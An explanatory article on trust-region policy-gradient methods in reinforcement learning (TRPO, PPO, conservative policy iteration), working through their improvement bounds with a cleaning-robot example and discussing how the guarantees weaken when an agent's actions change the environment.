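# Trust-region constraints in policy-gradient reinforcement learning and their behaviour when actions change the environment

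## Policy gradients and the problem of step size

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program (the agent) acts, receives a number (the reward) for how well things went, and adjusts its behaviour to increase that reward. Policy-gradient methods, a large family of reinforcement-learning algorithms, assign a probability to each action in each situation and gradually shift those probabilities towards actions that turned out well. Trust-region methods also limit how much a single update can change the agent's behaviour. The best known are TRPO, which Schulman, Levine and colleagues introduced in *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015), and its simpler successor PPO. Both are based on a proof that a sufficiently restricted update cannot make the agent worse.

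The proof assumes that the environment's rules stay the same while the agent learns. This assumption often fails, as when borrowers adjust to a bank's lending rule or drivers adjust to a self-driving car. How much the guarantee weakens depends on what has changed, which the field's standard terms are precise enough to describe.

### A robot and a door

Suppose a cleaning robot starts in a hall. At each step it can sweep, which earns 1 point and leaves it in the hall, or go through a door into a workshop, which earns nothing at that step. The door locks permanently behind it. In the workshop the robot earns 2 points at every step, whatever it does.

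The hall and the workshop are the two *states*, sweeping and entering are the two *actions*, and the points are the *reward*. The environment's *transition function* gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and action. Here, entering leads to the workshop with probability 1. The robot's *policy* gives the probability that it takes each action in each state. Suppose that in the hall the robot sweeps with probability 1/2 and enters with probability 1/2.

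The *return* is the total reward of a run, with later rewards counting for less. The *discount factor*, γ (gamma), is the number below 1 that multiplies a reward's weight for each step of delay. With γ = 0.8, a point one step away counts 0.8 and a point two steps away counts 0.64. The *value* of a state is the expected return from that state under the policy. The workshop's value is 2 + 1.6 + 1.28 + … = 10. The hall's value is 7.5. Sweeping gives 1 point now and 0.8 × 7.5 = 6 later, for a total of 7, while entering the workshop gives 0.8 × 10 = 8. The policy chooses between them by coin flip, so the hall's value is the average of the two.

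The *advantage* of an action is how much better it is than the policy's average behaviour in the same state, so entering has an advantage of +0.5 and sweeping has an advantage of −0.5. The *state-visitation distribution* is the share of discounted time that the policy spends in each state. The coin-tossing robot spends a third of its discounted time in the hall and two thirds in the workshop. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) gives the same definitions for any finite number of states and actions.

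### The policy gradient and its stale data

Improving a policy by small steps requires continuous parameters. The usual choice is a softmax policy, which gives each action a score and turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. With two actions, only the difference between the scores matters. Let θ be the score for entering minus the score for sweeping. The probability of entering is then 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), and θ = 0 gives the fair coin. In a large problem, a neural network computes the scores, and θ stands for all of its weights.

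The policy gradient is the direction in which to change θ so that the expected return V rises fastest. For a softmax policy π it has the form

∇V(θ) = 1/(1 − γ) × E[ ∇ log π(a | s) × A(s, a) ]

where E averages over states s in proportion to the policy's own visitation, and over actions a as the policy itself picks them. The factor ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction that makes action a more probable in state s. The advantage A(s, a) fixes how hard to push that way, and its sign decides between pushing and pulling. For the robot, the workshop drops out because nothing it does there makes any difference. The hall has weight 1/3, the factor ∇ log π is +0.5 for entering and −0.5 for sweeping, and the whole comes to 5 × 1/3 × 0.25, or about 0.42. The robot should raise θ.

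The transition function does not appear in the policy-gradient formula, so the robot can estimate the gradient without knowing how doors work. It acts for a while, records what happens, and averages. The environment still affects the gradient through the states the robot visits and the advantages it measures there. Both also depend on the policy, so an update makes the old records inaccurate for both. Suppose an update raises the probability of entering from 0.5 to 0.75. The hall's share of discounted time falls from a third to a quarter, and the advantage of entering falls from 0.5 to about 0.19, because the average behaviour it is measured against has improved.

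Methods that require data from the current policy are called *on-policy* (Rawat, 2026, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*). Collecting fresh data takes time and money, so it is tempting to make a large policy change with each batch. One way to do this is to keep the recorded states and advantages and vary only the action probabilities. Schulman and colleagues start from an estimate of the return built this way, now usually called the *surrogate objective*. At the old policy, the estimate has the same value and slope as the true return, so a small enough step that improves the estimate also improves the return. But they note that this gives no "guidance on how big of a step to take".

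If the robot always enters, the return estimated from the coin-toss data is 8.33, and the true return is 8. If it never enters, the estimate is 6.67 and the true return is 5. The estimated loss from switching to never entering is therefore 0.83, a third of the true loss of 2.5. The estimate is too low because the robot spent only a third of its time in the hall when the data were collected, but would spend all of its time there if it never entered.

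### Equal steps in parameters, unequal steps in behaviour

Keeping the change in θ small is a poor safeguard, because under the softmax the effect of a given change depends on the starting point. Raising θ by 2 from the fair coin takes the probability of entering from 50% to 88%. The same increase from θ = 6 takes it from 99.75% to 99.97%, a difference too small to notice in the robot's behaviour. No single step length suits both cases. The gradient also almost vanishes when the policy is nearly deterministic, and Agarwal and colleagues point out that gradient ascent can therefore be very slow to leave such a policy even when it is bad.

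With a neural network, the direction of the step matters too. *Simple Flow Gradient* (2026) measured how much updates to a policy pretrained from demonstrations changed its actions, on average, over a fixed set of test situations. A step in a random direction in weight space had to be about a hundred times as long as a step in the gradient direction to change the actions equally. Small changes in the actions preserved the policy's success rate, and larger ones made it drop sharply. A bound on the length of the parameter step therefore limits the change in behaviour only loosely.

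Too large a step can do more harm in reinforcement learning than in ordinary supervised learning. A bad update leaves supervised training data unchanged, but a reinforcement learner collects its next data with the damaged policy. *Zero Collapse* (Kumar, Areyan Viqueira and Greenwald, 2026) shows an example in a simulated repeated auction. Bids below 5 lose and earn nothing, while winning bids earn more the closer they are to 5, so learning pushes the policy towards that threshold. Once most bids fall below it, nearly every run returns zero. REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient algorithm, multiplies each term of its update by the sampled return, so a batch of zero returns produces an update of exactly zero.

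They also trained an actor-critic, which learns value estimates alongside the policy. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁸, all three runs improved, then dropped to near-zero reward and stayed there for the rest of the 500 training rounds. At 10⁻⁷, the collapse came much earlier. No run collapsed at 10⁻⁹, but learning was so slow that these runs give little evidence about what would have happened closer to the point of collapse. When Kumar and colleagues capped the length of the parameter step, REINFORCE kept a high reward in every run, but some actor-critic runs still collapsed. With only three runs per setting in one simulated auction, these results show that the failure is possible but give little indication of how common it is. The cap, as they note, limits how far the parameters move but not how much the action probabilities change as a result.

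### Measuring the distance between two policies

It is more sensible to measure the probabilities directly, and the theory uses two measures for this. *Total variation* (TV) is half the summed absolute difference between two distributions:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(x) − q(x)|

It is the amount of probability that has moved, and it lies between 0 and 1. The *KL divergence* (after Kullback and Leibler) averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities:

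KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) log( p(x) / q(x) )

Suppose that in the hall, the robot sweeps or enters with probability 0.5 each under its old policy, and sweeps with probability 0.25 and enters with probability 0.75 under a new one. The total variation between the policies is ½ × (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.25, because a quarter of the probability has moved from sweeping to entering. With natural logarithms, the KL divergence from old to new is 0.5 × log(0.5/0.25) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.75) = 0.347 − 0.203 = 0.144, and from new to old it is 0.131. KL divergence is therefore not a distance in the everyday sense, and a method that uses it has to specify the order of the policies.

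Pinsker's inequality links the two measures, and *Dynamics and Inference for Voter Model Processes* (2022) gives it as KL ≥ 2 × TV². In the example, the right-hand side is 0.125, slightly below both KL values. An upper limit on KL therefore also limits TV, but the reverse is not true. If the old policy takes some action once in a thousand times and the new policy never takes it, TV may be as little as 0.001, while KL from old to new is infinite.

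Either measure distinguishes the two parameter steps that looked alike. Raising θ by 2 from the fair coin gives a TV of 0.38 and a KL of 0.43, while the same step from θ = 6 gives 0.002 and 0.003. A policy has a separate distribution in every state, so comparing two whole policies requires either the largest difference over all states or some average. An average can hide a drastic change in a state that the old policy seldom visited.

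### Three meanings of "changing the environment"

TV and KL measure how far the policy has moved, but not whether the environment has changed with it. The phrase "the agent's actions change the environment" covers at least three situations.

The robot's door has a lasting effect even though the transition function is fixed. Once inside, the robot never sees the hall again, but the rule "entering leads to the workshop, and the workshop leads to itself" was the same before and after. An environment without such traps is called *ergodic*. In the definition of *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (2021), for any two states, some policy must reach the second from the first. Many guarantees for learning by exploration rely on this, although *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) observes that most physical systems do not satisfy it, since they would break first. An irreversible change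 can also be harmless or useful. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) contrasts a dropped glass with cream stirred into coffee, and the robot's workshop gives twice the reward of the hall. A proof that assumes a fixed transition function still applies to the locked door, because the lock is part of that function, but a guarantee about average return does not ensure that the robot can get back.

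Lending is different. In an example from Basu, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Policy Gradient*, a bank approves or refuses loans by credit score, and the average score in the population drifts in response to the bank's approval rate:

next average = (1 − β) × present average + β × f(approval rate)

The function f describes how the population responds, and β, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the response. When β = 0, the population ignores the bank and the problem is an ordinary one. When β > 0, the best approval threshold for today's applicants generally differs from the best one for the applicants that the threshold itself brings about. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) generalises this by letting both the transition function and the rewards depend on the deployed policy. The literature calls such policy-dependent environments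 "performative". Because the response may take time, *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (2024) lets each new environment depend on the previous one as well as on the policy. A proof that assumes a fixed transition function evaluates the new policy in the environment that the old policy produced, not the one where the new policy will run.

The modeller partly chooses whether to treat a change in the environment as a lasting effect of actions or as dependence on the policy. If borrowers' finances respond only to the loans they receive, the modeller can add those finances to the state, and the transition function is fixed again. This does not work for the bank in the equation, because the next average depends on the approval rate, a property of the whole policy that no single decision determines. It also would not work if applicants read the published rule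 and prepared for it before any loan was made.

Other learners are a third source of change. Suppose a second robot must hold the workshop door open for the first to enter. If it does so nine times in ten, entering succeeds with probability 0.9. If it later learns to stay at the far end of the building, the same action in the same hall almost never succeeds. The building and the rule that takes both robots' actions as input are unchanged, but the first robot's *effective* transition function, which averages over the other's current behaviour, is different. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same point about teammates in general. This is a problem for a proof that assumes a fixed transition function, because the function can shift even when the agent's own policy does not, so limiting the agent's own step limits only part of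 the change.

The set of available actions can also change, for example when the robot gains an arm or an operator gives it control of a second robot. The proof compares two policies over the same actions, but the old policy is not defined for the new action. If its probability is set to zero, the KL divergence from any policy that uses the action to the old policy is infinite.

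## Proofs for a fixed environment: how far a policy can move and still improve

If the transition function does not respond to the policy and the set of actions stays the same, an exact formula gives the change in return from any update, however large. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved it, and the bounds behind trust-region methods build on it. Researchers now call it the performance difference lemma. Write J(π) for the expected return of policy π from the start of a run. For an old policy π and a new policy π′,

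J(π′) − J(π) = 1/(1 − γ) × E_new[ A(s, a) ]

where E_new averages over states as the new policy visits them and over actions as the new policy picks them. The advantages A are those of the old policy. Take the robot that tossed a coin in the hall and now never enters the workshop. It spends all of its time in the hall, where sweeping had an advantage of −0.5, and with γ = 0.8 the factor in front is 5. The change is −2.5, which takes the return from 7.5 to 5.

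The proof works by cancelling terms. An action's advantage is its reward plus γ times the old value of the next state, averaged over the possible next states, minus the old value of the present state. When these advantages are discounted and summed along a run of the new policy, the old value of every state after the first is added at one step and subtracted at the next. Only the first state's value does not cancel, so the sum is the new policy's return minus the old policy's value at the start. If the robot sweeps once and then enters, its discounted advantages come to −0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = −0.1, and its return is 7.4, or 0.1 below the old value of 7.5. The values cancel because the transition function that defines the old advantages also generates the new run.

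An update needs no limit if the new policy's expected advantage is zero or more in every state, because the average in the lemma then cannot be negative and the return cannot fall. This is why policy iteration, an older method that switches to the action with the highest advantage in each state, improves the policy when its advantages are exact. Schulman and colleagues note that in large problems, estimation and approximation errors usually leave some states with a negative expected advantage. Whether the update still helps then depends on how often the new policy visits those states, but the recorded data come from the old policy.

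### The surrogate and its error

The surrogate objective replaces the new policy's visitation with the old policy's:

L(π′) = J(π) + 1/(1 − γ) × E_old[ A(s, a) ]

Here E_old averages over the old policy's state distribution, but the actions still come from the new policy. According to *Safe Policy Iteration*, the reasoning behind this swap is that similar policies lead to similar states, in which case the old policy's action values give a good estimate of the new policy's performance.

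The estimate can be badly wrong when the two policies are dissimilar. Suppose the workshop offers a second action, idling, which earns nothing, and that the old policy never idles but enters the workshop only once in a hundred tries. Its return is 5.14. An update to a neural network might change both behaviours at once, so that the robot always enters and then always idles. The new policy's true return is 0, but the surrogate estimates 18.5, more than twice the best return the robot could earn. The surrogate gives idling almost no weight because the old policy spent less than 4% of its discounted time in the workshop.

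As the step gets smaller, the surrogate's error shrinks faster than the gain. The old policy's expected advantage over itself is zero in every state, so a step of size α creates expected advantages roughly proportional to α. It also shifts the visitation by an amount roughly proportional to α. The surrogate omits only the product of the two, which is of order α². In the original example, raising the coin-tossing robot's probability of entering from 0.5 to 0.6 gives an estimated gain of 0.167 and a true gain of 0.147. Raising it to 0.51 gives an estimated gain of 0.01667 and a true gain of 0.01645, so a step one tenth the size produces about one ninetieth of the error.

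The estimate is too high in both cases. The robot example is a counterexample, at every step size, to Rawat's description of the surrogate as a lower bound on the return near the old policy. Getting a lower bound requires subtracting a penalty, and most of the theory concerns how large that penalty must be.

### Conservative policy iteration

Kakade and Langford worked out the penalty for one kind of update. Their algorithm, conservative policy iteration, looks for a policy π′ whose actions have a high average advantage in the states that the current policy visits. It then moves only part of the way:

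π_new = (1 − α) π + α π′

At each step the agent follows π′ with probability α and the old policy otherwise. In every state the mixture's expected advantage is exactly α times that of π′, so the estimated gain is linear in α. Let Ā be the average advantage of π′ over the old policy's visitation, and let ε′ be the largest absolute expected advantage of π′ in any state. Then

J(π_new) − J(π) ≥ α/(1 − γ) × [ Ā − 2αγε′ / (1 − γ(1 − α)) ]

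The subtracted term accounts for runs in which the agent has already followed π′ at least once and so may be in a state the old policy would not have reached. Kakade and Langford mention that a two-state example attains this bound for every α, so no tighter bound holds for mixtures in general.

For the robot, let π′ be the policy that always enters. Then Ā is 1/6 and ε′ is 0.5, and the formula guarantees an improvement for α below 0.05. An α of 0.05 raises the probability of entering from 50% to 52.5%. In fact, any increase helps, because the hall is the only state where the choice matters and entering is the better choice there.

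The full algorithm estimates Ā from sampled runs, stops if it is small, and otherwise mixes π′ into the current policy and repeats. Kakade and Langford multiply every return by 1 − γ, which keeps it between 0 and the largest reward R. On that scale, a mixing weight of (1 − γ)Ā/(4R) guarantees a gain of at least Ā²/(8R). Because the return cannot exceed R, the number of gains of that size is limited. With high probability the algorithm stops within 72(R/τ)² rounds, regardless of the number of states, where τ is how far the Ā of the chosen π′ may fall short of the best possible.

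When the algorithm stops, no policy has a large average advantage over the current one in the states the algorithm samples. The current policy may still be far from optimal, because an optimal policy may mostly visit other states. Kakade and Langford's bound on the remaining gap contains the largest ratio between the optimal policy's visitation of a state and the current policy's, which can be very large.

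### From mixtures to arbitrary policies

Mixtures are awkward for neural networks. Averaging the action probabilities of two networks does not usually give the probabilities of any single network of the same shape, so an exact implementation would have to keep every past network. Schulman and colleagues removed the restriction. In their Theorem 1, α is the largest total variation between the old and new policies in any state, and ε is the largest absolute advantage of any action in any state:

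J(π_new) ≥ L(π_new) − 4εγα² / (1 − γ)²

The theorem is still in use: *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026), which concerns the training of language models, takes it as its starting point.

The main proof compares two runs, one under each policy, that share their random numbers. If the total variation distance between the policies is at most α in every state, one can draw the two actions jointly so that they match with probability at least 1 − α. As long as the actions match, the shared random numbers ensure that both runs visit the same states. The probability that the runs have diverged before step t is therefore at most 1 − (1 − α)^t, or about tα when α is small.

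Separation alone does not make the surrogate wrong at step t. The new policy's choice at that step also has to differ in expected advantage from the old policy's, and in any state that difference is at most 2αε, because the two policies pick the same action all but a fraction α of the time. Each of the two separated runs can contribute this much, so the error at step t is at most 4αε × (1 − (1 − α)^t). In short, the surrogate counts the effect of the first disagreement correctly, and its error comes from runs with two or more. Discounting and adding up over all steps gives

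4εγα² / [ (1 − γ)(1 − γ(1 − α)) ]

and dropping the α in the denominator gives the simpler penalty in the theorem.

A second proof reaches the same constant by algebra. It represents the change of policy as a change in the matrix of state-to-state probabilities and expands the return in powers of that change. The first-order term is the surrogate's gain, and the remaining terms together are no larger than the penalty.

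For the coin-tossing robot, the penalty is 40α². If the robot enters with probability 0.6, the penalty is 0.4, which exceeds the estimated gain of 0.167, so the theorem does not guarantee improvement. It guarantees improvement only up to a probability of about 0.54. For small steps, the surrogate's actual error is about 2.2α², or about an eighteenth of the penalty.

Schulman and colleagues then pass from total variation to KL divergence. They use the inequality TV² ≤ KL, which lets them replace α² with the largest KL divergence in any state:

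J(π_new) ≥ L(π_new) − C × KL_max, with C = 4εγ/(1 − γ)²

Pinsker's inequality is twice as strong as the one they use, so C could be half as large.

Let M be the right-hand side of the bound. M equals the true return at the old policy, where the KL divergence is zero, and is at most the true return everywhere else. So if the algorithm finds a policy with a higher M than the old one, the true return must rise by at least as much. Repeating this gives a sequence of policies whose returns never fall, which is the monotonic improvement guarantee. The algorithm does not have to find the highest M, provided that its search never ends at a lower M than it started from.

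### Why small steps work, and how small they have to be

Suppose the surrogate rises by g for each unit of α in some direction, while the penalty is Cα². The guaranteed change is then gα − Cα², which is positive for every α between 0 and g/C. A short enough step therefore guarantees improvement, however small g is and however large C is. The guaranteed gain is largest at α = g/(2C), where it equals g²/(4C).

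If the penalty were kα, with k greater than g, no step would be guaranteed to improve the policy, because shortening the step would reduce the gain and the penalty in the same proportion. The trust-region guarantee that a small enough step improves the policy therefore depends on the error being quadratic. This matters when transition functions respond to the policy, because their response can add an error that is linear in the step.

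In practice γ is often close to 1, and the constants become severe. At γ = 0.99 the penalty is 4 × 0.99/0.01² = 39,600 times εα². The surrogate's gain cannot exceed 2αε/(1 − γ), or 200αε, since the expected advantage in any state is at most 2αε. Even in the most favourable case, then, the theorem guarantees an improvement only for

α < (1 − γ)/(2γ) ≈ 0.005

For an agent that chooses between two actions with equal probability, this means moving one action's probability from 50% to 50.5%. The KL version is stricter and requires a KL divergence below about 0.000013 in every state. The best guaranteed gain from a single update is ε/(4γ), about a quarter of the largest advantage. At γ = 0.999, the limit on α drops to 0.0005.

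The limit is this small partly because the arithmetic is loose. Keeping the α in the denominator, as in the longer formula above, doubles the limit at γ = 0.99 to about 0.01. The factor 1/(1 − γ)² is harder to remove. With γ = 0.99, an agent looks roughly 100 steps ahead. The old and new policies can disagree at any of those steps, and each disagreement can alter every later step, so the possible damage grows with the square of the horizon. For runs of a fixed length T, the corresponding bound in *Proximal Policy Optimization for Amortized Discrete Sampling* (2026) contains the factor T(T − 1).

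Schulman and colleagues acknowledge that steps of the theoretical size would be "very small", and Rawat calls them unusable. TRPO replaces the penalty with a limit on KL divergence that the user chooses. The theorem shows that a safe step exists and what its length depends on, but practitioners take steps far outside the range it covers. An update beyond that range may well improve the policy, as most of the robot's would.

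### Average divergence in place of the maximum

Theorem 1 depends on the largest change in any state, so a drastic change in one state that the agent almost never sees makes the whole penalty large. Achiam (2016), in *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration*, replaced this maximum with an average over the states that the old policy visits. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, used the same bound to design a method that also limits costs such as damage to a robot:

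J(π′) − J(π) ≥ 1/(1 − γ) × E_old[ A(s, a) − (2γε′/(1 − γ)) × TV(s) ]

TV(s) is the total variation between the two policies in state s, and ε′ is now the largest absolute expected advantage of the new policy in any state. The result is possible because the total variation between the two state-visitation distributions is at most γ/(1 − γ) times the average total variation between the policies. When the coin-tossing robot raises its probability of entering to 0.75, the average total variation is a third of 0.25, or 0.083. The bound allows the hall's share of discounted time to change by up to 0.33, but it actually changes by 0.083.

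The new penalty is still quadratic in the size of the step. It multiplies the step size by ε′, which also shrinks with the step because the new policy's expected advantage in a state is at most 2ε × TV(s). For the robot, the bound guarantees improvement up to a 0.625 probability of entering, compared with 0.54 under Theorem 1. The guaranteed range is three times as wide because the robot spends only a third of its discounted time in the hall, the one state where its policy changes.

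Replacing ε′ with a constant undoes this. Achiam's general algorithm uses the largest advantage of any single action, ε, so that the penalty coefficient doesn't depend on the new policy. The penalty is then 2γε/(1 − γ) per unit of average total variation, while the surrogate can gain at most 2ε per unit. The penalty therefore exceeds any possible gain when γ is above one half, and at γ = 0.99 it is 99 times the largest possible gain. The return never falls, but only because the best update is to leave the policy unchanged in every state it visits. Achiam also suggests a smaller, heuristic constant, which lets the policy move but gives up the guarantee.

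Achiam and colleagues derive from the same bound a limit on how badly one trust-region update can go wrong. If the update keeps the average KL divergence at or below δ and does not lower the surrogate, then

J(π_new) − J(π) ≥ −√(2δ) × γε′/(1 − γ)²

Unlike Theorem 1, this bound applies to the average constraint that practical algorithms use. It limits the loss but does not guarantee a gain, and the limit is often too loose to be informative. For γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, it allows the return to fall by 1,400 times ε′. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no return can exceed 100, so the bound excludes nothing once ε′ is above about 0.07.

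### What the proofs assume

All of these results require the transition function and the rewards to be the same for both policies. Otherwise two runs with the same actions and random numbers could reach different states, and the coupling argument would fail at its first step. The environment may still change over time, as long as it would change in the same way under either policy. *Non-stationary and Varying-discounting Markov Decision Processes for Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Allen, 2025) lets the transition probabilities and the discount factor vary from step to step, and recovers both the performance difference lemma and a penalty quadratic in α. Here α is the largest total variation over all states and all later steps, and the policy may also depend on time. The proof also requires a condition on the discount factors that runs of limited length satisfy automatically. The paper's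 experiments test other algorithms, so only the proof supports this result.

"Fixed" thus means independent of the policy. The guarantee allows for changes such as nightfall or a known timetable, but not for borrowers who react to a lending rule. The lecture notes *Approximate Planning* include versions of the lemma that compare two policies in two different environments, and analysing the lending case requires something similar.

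The proofs also assume exact advantages. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025) reports that policy iteration improves steadily when it stores a separate value for each state, but that errors in an approximate value function often misdirect its updates. Achiam showed that if the estimated advantages in state s are wrong by at most c(s), the penalty inside the average grows by 2c(s) × TV(s). This addition is linear in the step, so a shorter step does not help. Moving the robot towards entering yields an expected advantage of 1 for each unit of total variation in the hall, so a possible error of 0.5 in its estimates would cancel the guarantee at every step size, and only better estimates could restore it. Averaging over sampled states adds further error, which the theorems leave out.

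Theorem 1 also requires a limit on how much the policy changes in every state. *Fibration Policy Optimization* (2026) calls the largest total variation intractable to compute over large state spaces and substitutes the largest value in the sample, which omits any unsampled state. The average-divergence bounds only partly remove this requirement, because ε′ is still a maximum over all states. *Align and Filter* (2026) notes that this makes the bound difficult to optimise exactly. An agent cannot directly measure either maximum over states it has not visited.

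All these bounds apply to the average return over runs from a given distribution of starting states, so a single run may still go worse than before. Estimating that average takes repeated starts. Kakade and Langford assume that the agent can restart from a distribution the designer chooses, and they call this a much stronger assumption than having only "irreversible" experience, in which the agent follows one trajectory and can never go back.

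## How TRPO, clipping and KL penalties limit the update

The theorem guarantees improvement only for steps too small to be practical, so TRPO and PPO keep just its general idea of raising the surrogate objective while staying close to the old policy. They use a batch of recorded data to estimate both the surrogate and the distance between the new and old policies.

The batch contains only actions that the old policy chose, so to estimate how a new policy would do in the same states, both methods weight each recorded action by its *probability ratio*, the new policy's probability of that action divided by the old policy's. If the coin-tossing robot's new policy enters the workshop with probability 0.6, each recorded entry has weight 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 and each recorded sweep has weight 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. The average of ratio times advantage is the surrogate's estimated gain, apart from the constant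 factor 1/(1 − γ), which PPO leaves out.

### TRPO's constraint

TRPO looks for the parameters with the highest surrogate objective, subject to

average over recorded states of KL(old ‖ new) ≤ δ

Schulman and colleagues used δ = 0.01 in all their experiments, and *A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control* (2026) uses the same value for a simulated vehicle that follows a pipeline.

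With this constraint, TRPO no longer meets three conditions of the theorem. First, it accepts any update within the limit δ that improves the surrogate, even if the gain is smaller than the theorem's penalty. Schulman and colleagues used a limit instead of a smaller penalty because they found it hard to choose a penalty coefficient reliably.

TRPO also limits the average KL divergence instead of the largest, because limiting the largest would require one constraint per state. With an average limit of 0.01, the KL divergence in a state that makes up 1% of the batch can reach 1 if the policy changes nowhere else. That is enough to raise the probability of one of two actions from 50% to 96%. Applying the 0.01 limit to every state would cap that probability at 57%.

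Finally, TRPO replaces exact advantages with estimates from sampled rewards. It can add up the discounted rewards along each run. A variant called *vine* goes back to saved states and tries several actions from each, which gives much less noisy estimates but takes many more simulated steps. It also requires restoring the system to an earlier state, which is usually possible only in simulation.

### Finding the step

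With the batch in hand, TRPO approximates the surrogate's gain by a straight line and the KL divergence by a quadratic:

surrogate gain ≈ gᵀΔθ

average KL ≈ ½ Δθᵀ F Δθ

Here Δθ is the change in the parameters and g is the surrogate's gradient. The KL divergence has no linear term because it is zero at the old policy and never negative, so doubling a small step roughly quadruples it. F is the *Fisher information matrix*, which measures how sensitive the action probabilities are to the parameters, averaged over the recorded states. Under these approximations the best step is

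Δθ = √(2δ / gᵀF⁻¹g) × F⁻¹g

The direction F⁻¹g is the *natural gradient*, which increases the objective fastest for a given KL divergence, whereas the ordinary gradient does so for a given length of parameter step. Kakade's earlier natural policy gradient method uses a fixed step size along this direction. TRPO rescales the step at every update so that the predicted KL divergence equals δ.

The robot has a single parameter θ, so only the length of its step needs to be calculated. Its gradient g is 5 × 1/3 × 0.25 = 0.417, and F is 1/3 × 0.25 = 0.083. With δ = 0.01, the formula gives a step of 0.49, which raises the probability of entering from 50% to 62%. Theorem 1 guarantees improvement only up to 54%. The factor 0.25 is the probability of entering times the probability of sweeping, and it makes the ordinary gradient vanish near a deterministic policy. It cancels in the natural gradient because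 it appears in both g and F, as does the factor 1/3, the hall's share of the robot's time.

For a neural network, F is too large to write out in full. Schulman and colleagues' network for Atari games had 33,500 parameters, which is small by present standards, but its Fisher matrix would have had over a billion entries. TRPO therefore uses the *conjugate gradient* algorithm, which solves Fx = g approximately using only products of F with individual vectors. The algorithm starts from x = 0 and improves x along one direction at a time, choosing each direction so that it does not undo earlier progress.

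Ten conjugate-gradient iterations were enough in Schulman and colleagues' experiments. Each iteration needs a Fisher-vector product, which takes about as much computation as a gradient, so a simple implementation would spend over 90% of its computation on these products. Computing them on a tenth of the data reduces the total to about one extra gradient. TRPO still takes a fair amount of computation, according to the textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), because the amount grows with the size of the policy, the batch and the number of iterations.

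### The line search

The quadratic approximation can fail badly near a deterministic policy. Suppose the robot enters 99.75% of the time (θ = 6) and a noisy batch makes sweeping look better. F is tiny, so the formula gives a step of 6.4, which would cut the probability of entering to 41%. The predicted average KL divergence is 0.01, but the actual average is 0.17.

TRPO corrects this with a *line search*. It recomputes the surrogate and the average KL divergence at the proposed policy, without the approximations, and shortens the step until the surrogate has risen and the divergence is within the limit. In the example, halving the step once is enough. The probability of entering falls to 94% and the average KL divergence to 0.0095. Schulman and colleagues report that without the line search, the algorithm occasionally took steps that ruined the policy.

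The shortened step still makes the robot's policy slightly worse, because entering is the better action. The line search cannot detect this because it reuses the same incorrect advantage estimates.

The theorem applies to any new policy, however the algorithm found it, so TRPO's search for a step does not break any further condition of the theorem. A poor conjugate-gradient solution loses some of the possible gain. The line search calculates the surrogate and the KL divergence directly instead of relying on their linear and quadratic approximations. But these calculations cover only the sampled states and use estimated advantages, so a rise in the surrogate does not guarantee a rise in the return.

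### PPO's clipped objective

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, wanted similar reliability from ordinary gradient steps. TRPO is complicated to implement, and they note that it does not work with dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, or with a policy and value estimate that share parameters. PPO drops the constraint and changes the objective instead. For each recorded action with ratio r and advantage A, it maximises

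min( r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

The clip function returns r inside the interval and the nearer endpoint outside it. With ε = 0.2, the value that Schulman and colleagues suggest, the interval runs from 0.8 to 1.2. What happens depends on the sign of the advantage and on whether the ratio is inside the interval. Outside it, the side matters too:

| Advantage | Ratio | r × A | Clipped r × A | Objective (the smaller) | Effect of this sample's gradient |
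|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 1.1, inside | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | Raises the action's probability |
| +0.5 | 1.5, above | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.60 | None |
| +0.5 | 0.6, below | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 | Raises the action's probability |
| −0.5 | 0.9, inside | −0.45 | −0.45 | −0.45 | Lowers the action's probability |
| −0.5 | 0.6, below | −0.30 | −0.40 | −0.40 | None |
| −0.5 | 1.5, above | −0.75 | −0.60 | −0.75 | Lowers the action's probability |

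Clipping removes the gradient only when a good action has become more than 20% more likely than under the old policy, or a bad one more than 20% less likely. If a good action has become less likely, the minimum selects the unclipped term, and the gradient can still correct the mistake. *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2019) points out that this correction would be lost without the minimum.

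A full PPO update starts with a batch of fresh runs and advantage estimates from a learned value function. PPO divides the batch into minibatches, takes a gradient step on each, and usually goes through the batch several times. It then discards the data, and the new policy becomes the old policy for the next update.

### Why clipping is not a limit

At the first gradient step, the new and old policies are identical, so every ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect. The step follows the ordinary policy gradient, and its length depends on the learning rate. If it raises the robot's θ from 0 to 4, the probability of entering rises from 50% to 98%. The ratio is then 1.96 for entering and 0.04 for sweeping. Both ratios have moved outside the clipping interval in the direction that the objective rewards. The objective is flat there, so the remaining gradient steps neither push the policy further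 nor pull it back from 98%.

A ratio outside the clipping interval can keep moving outwards. All samples share the network's weights, so a step that improves the objective on other samples may also change a clipped sample's ratio. Wang and colleagues prove that a small enough step moves the clipped ratio further out whenever the overall gradient points in a direction that pushes it that way. They also say that momentum, which carries part of earlier steps into later ones, can have the same effect.

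A ratio inside the interval also doesn't guarantee a small KL divergence. Suppose a state has three actions with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the batch contains only the first. A new policy could keep the first action at 0.5, cut the third to one in a million, and give the difference to the second. The recorded ratio would be exactly 1, but the KL divergence in that state would be 2.3. Wang and colleagues show that when there are at least three actions, or when actions are continuous, the KL divergence has no upper bound even if the ratio stays inside the interval.

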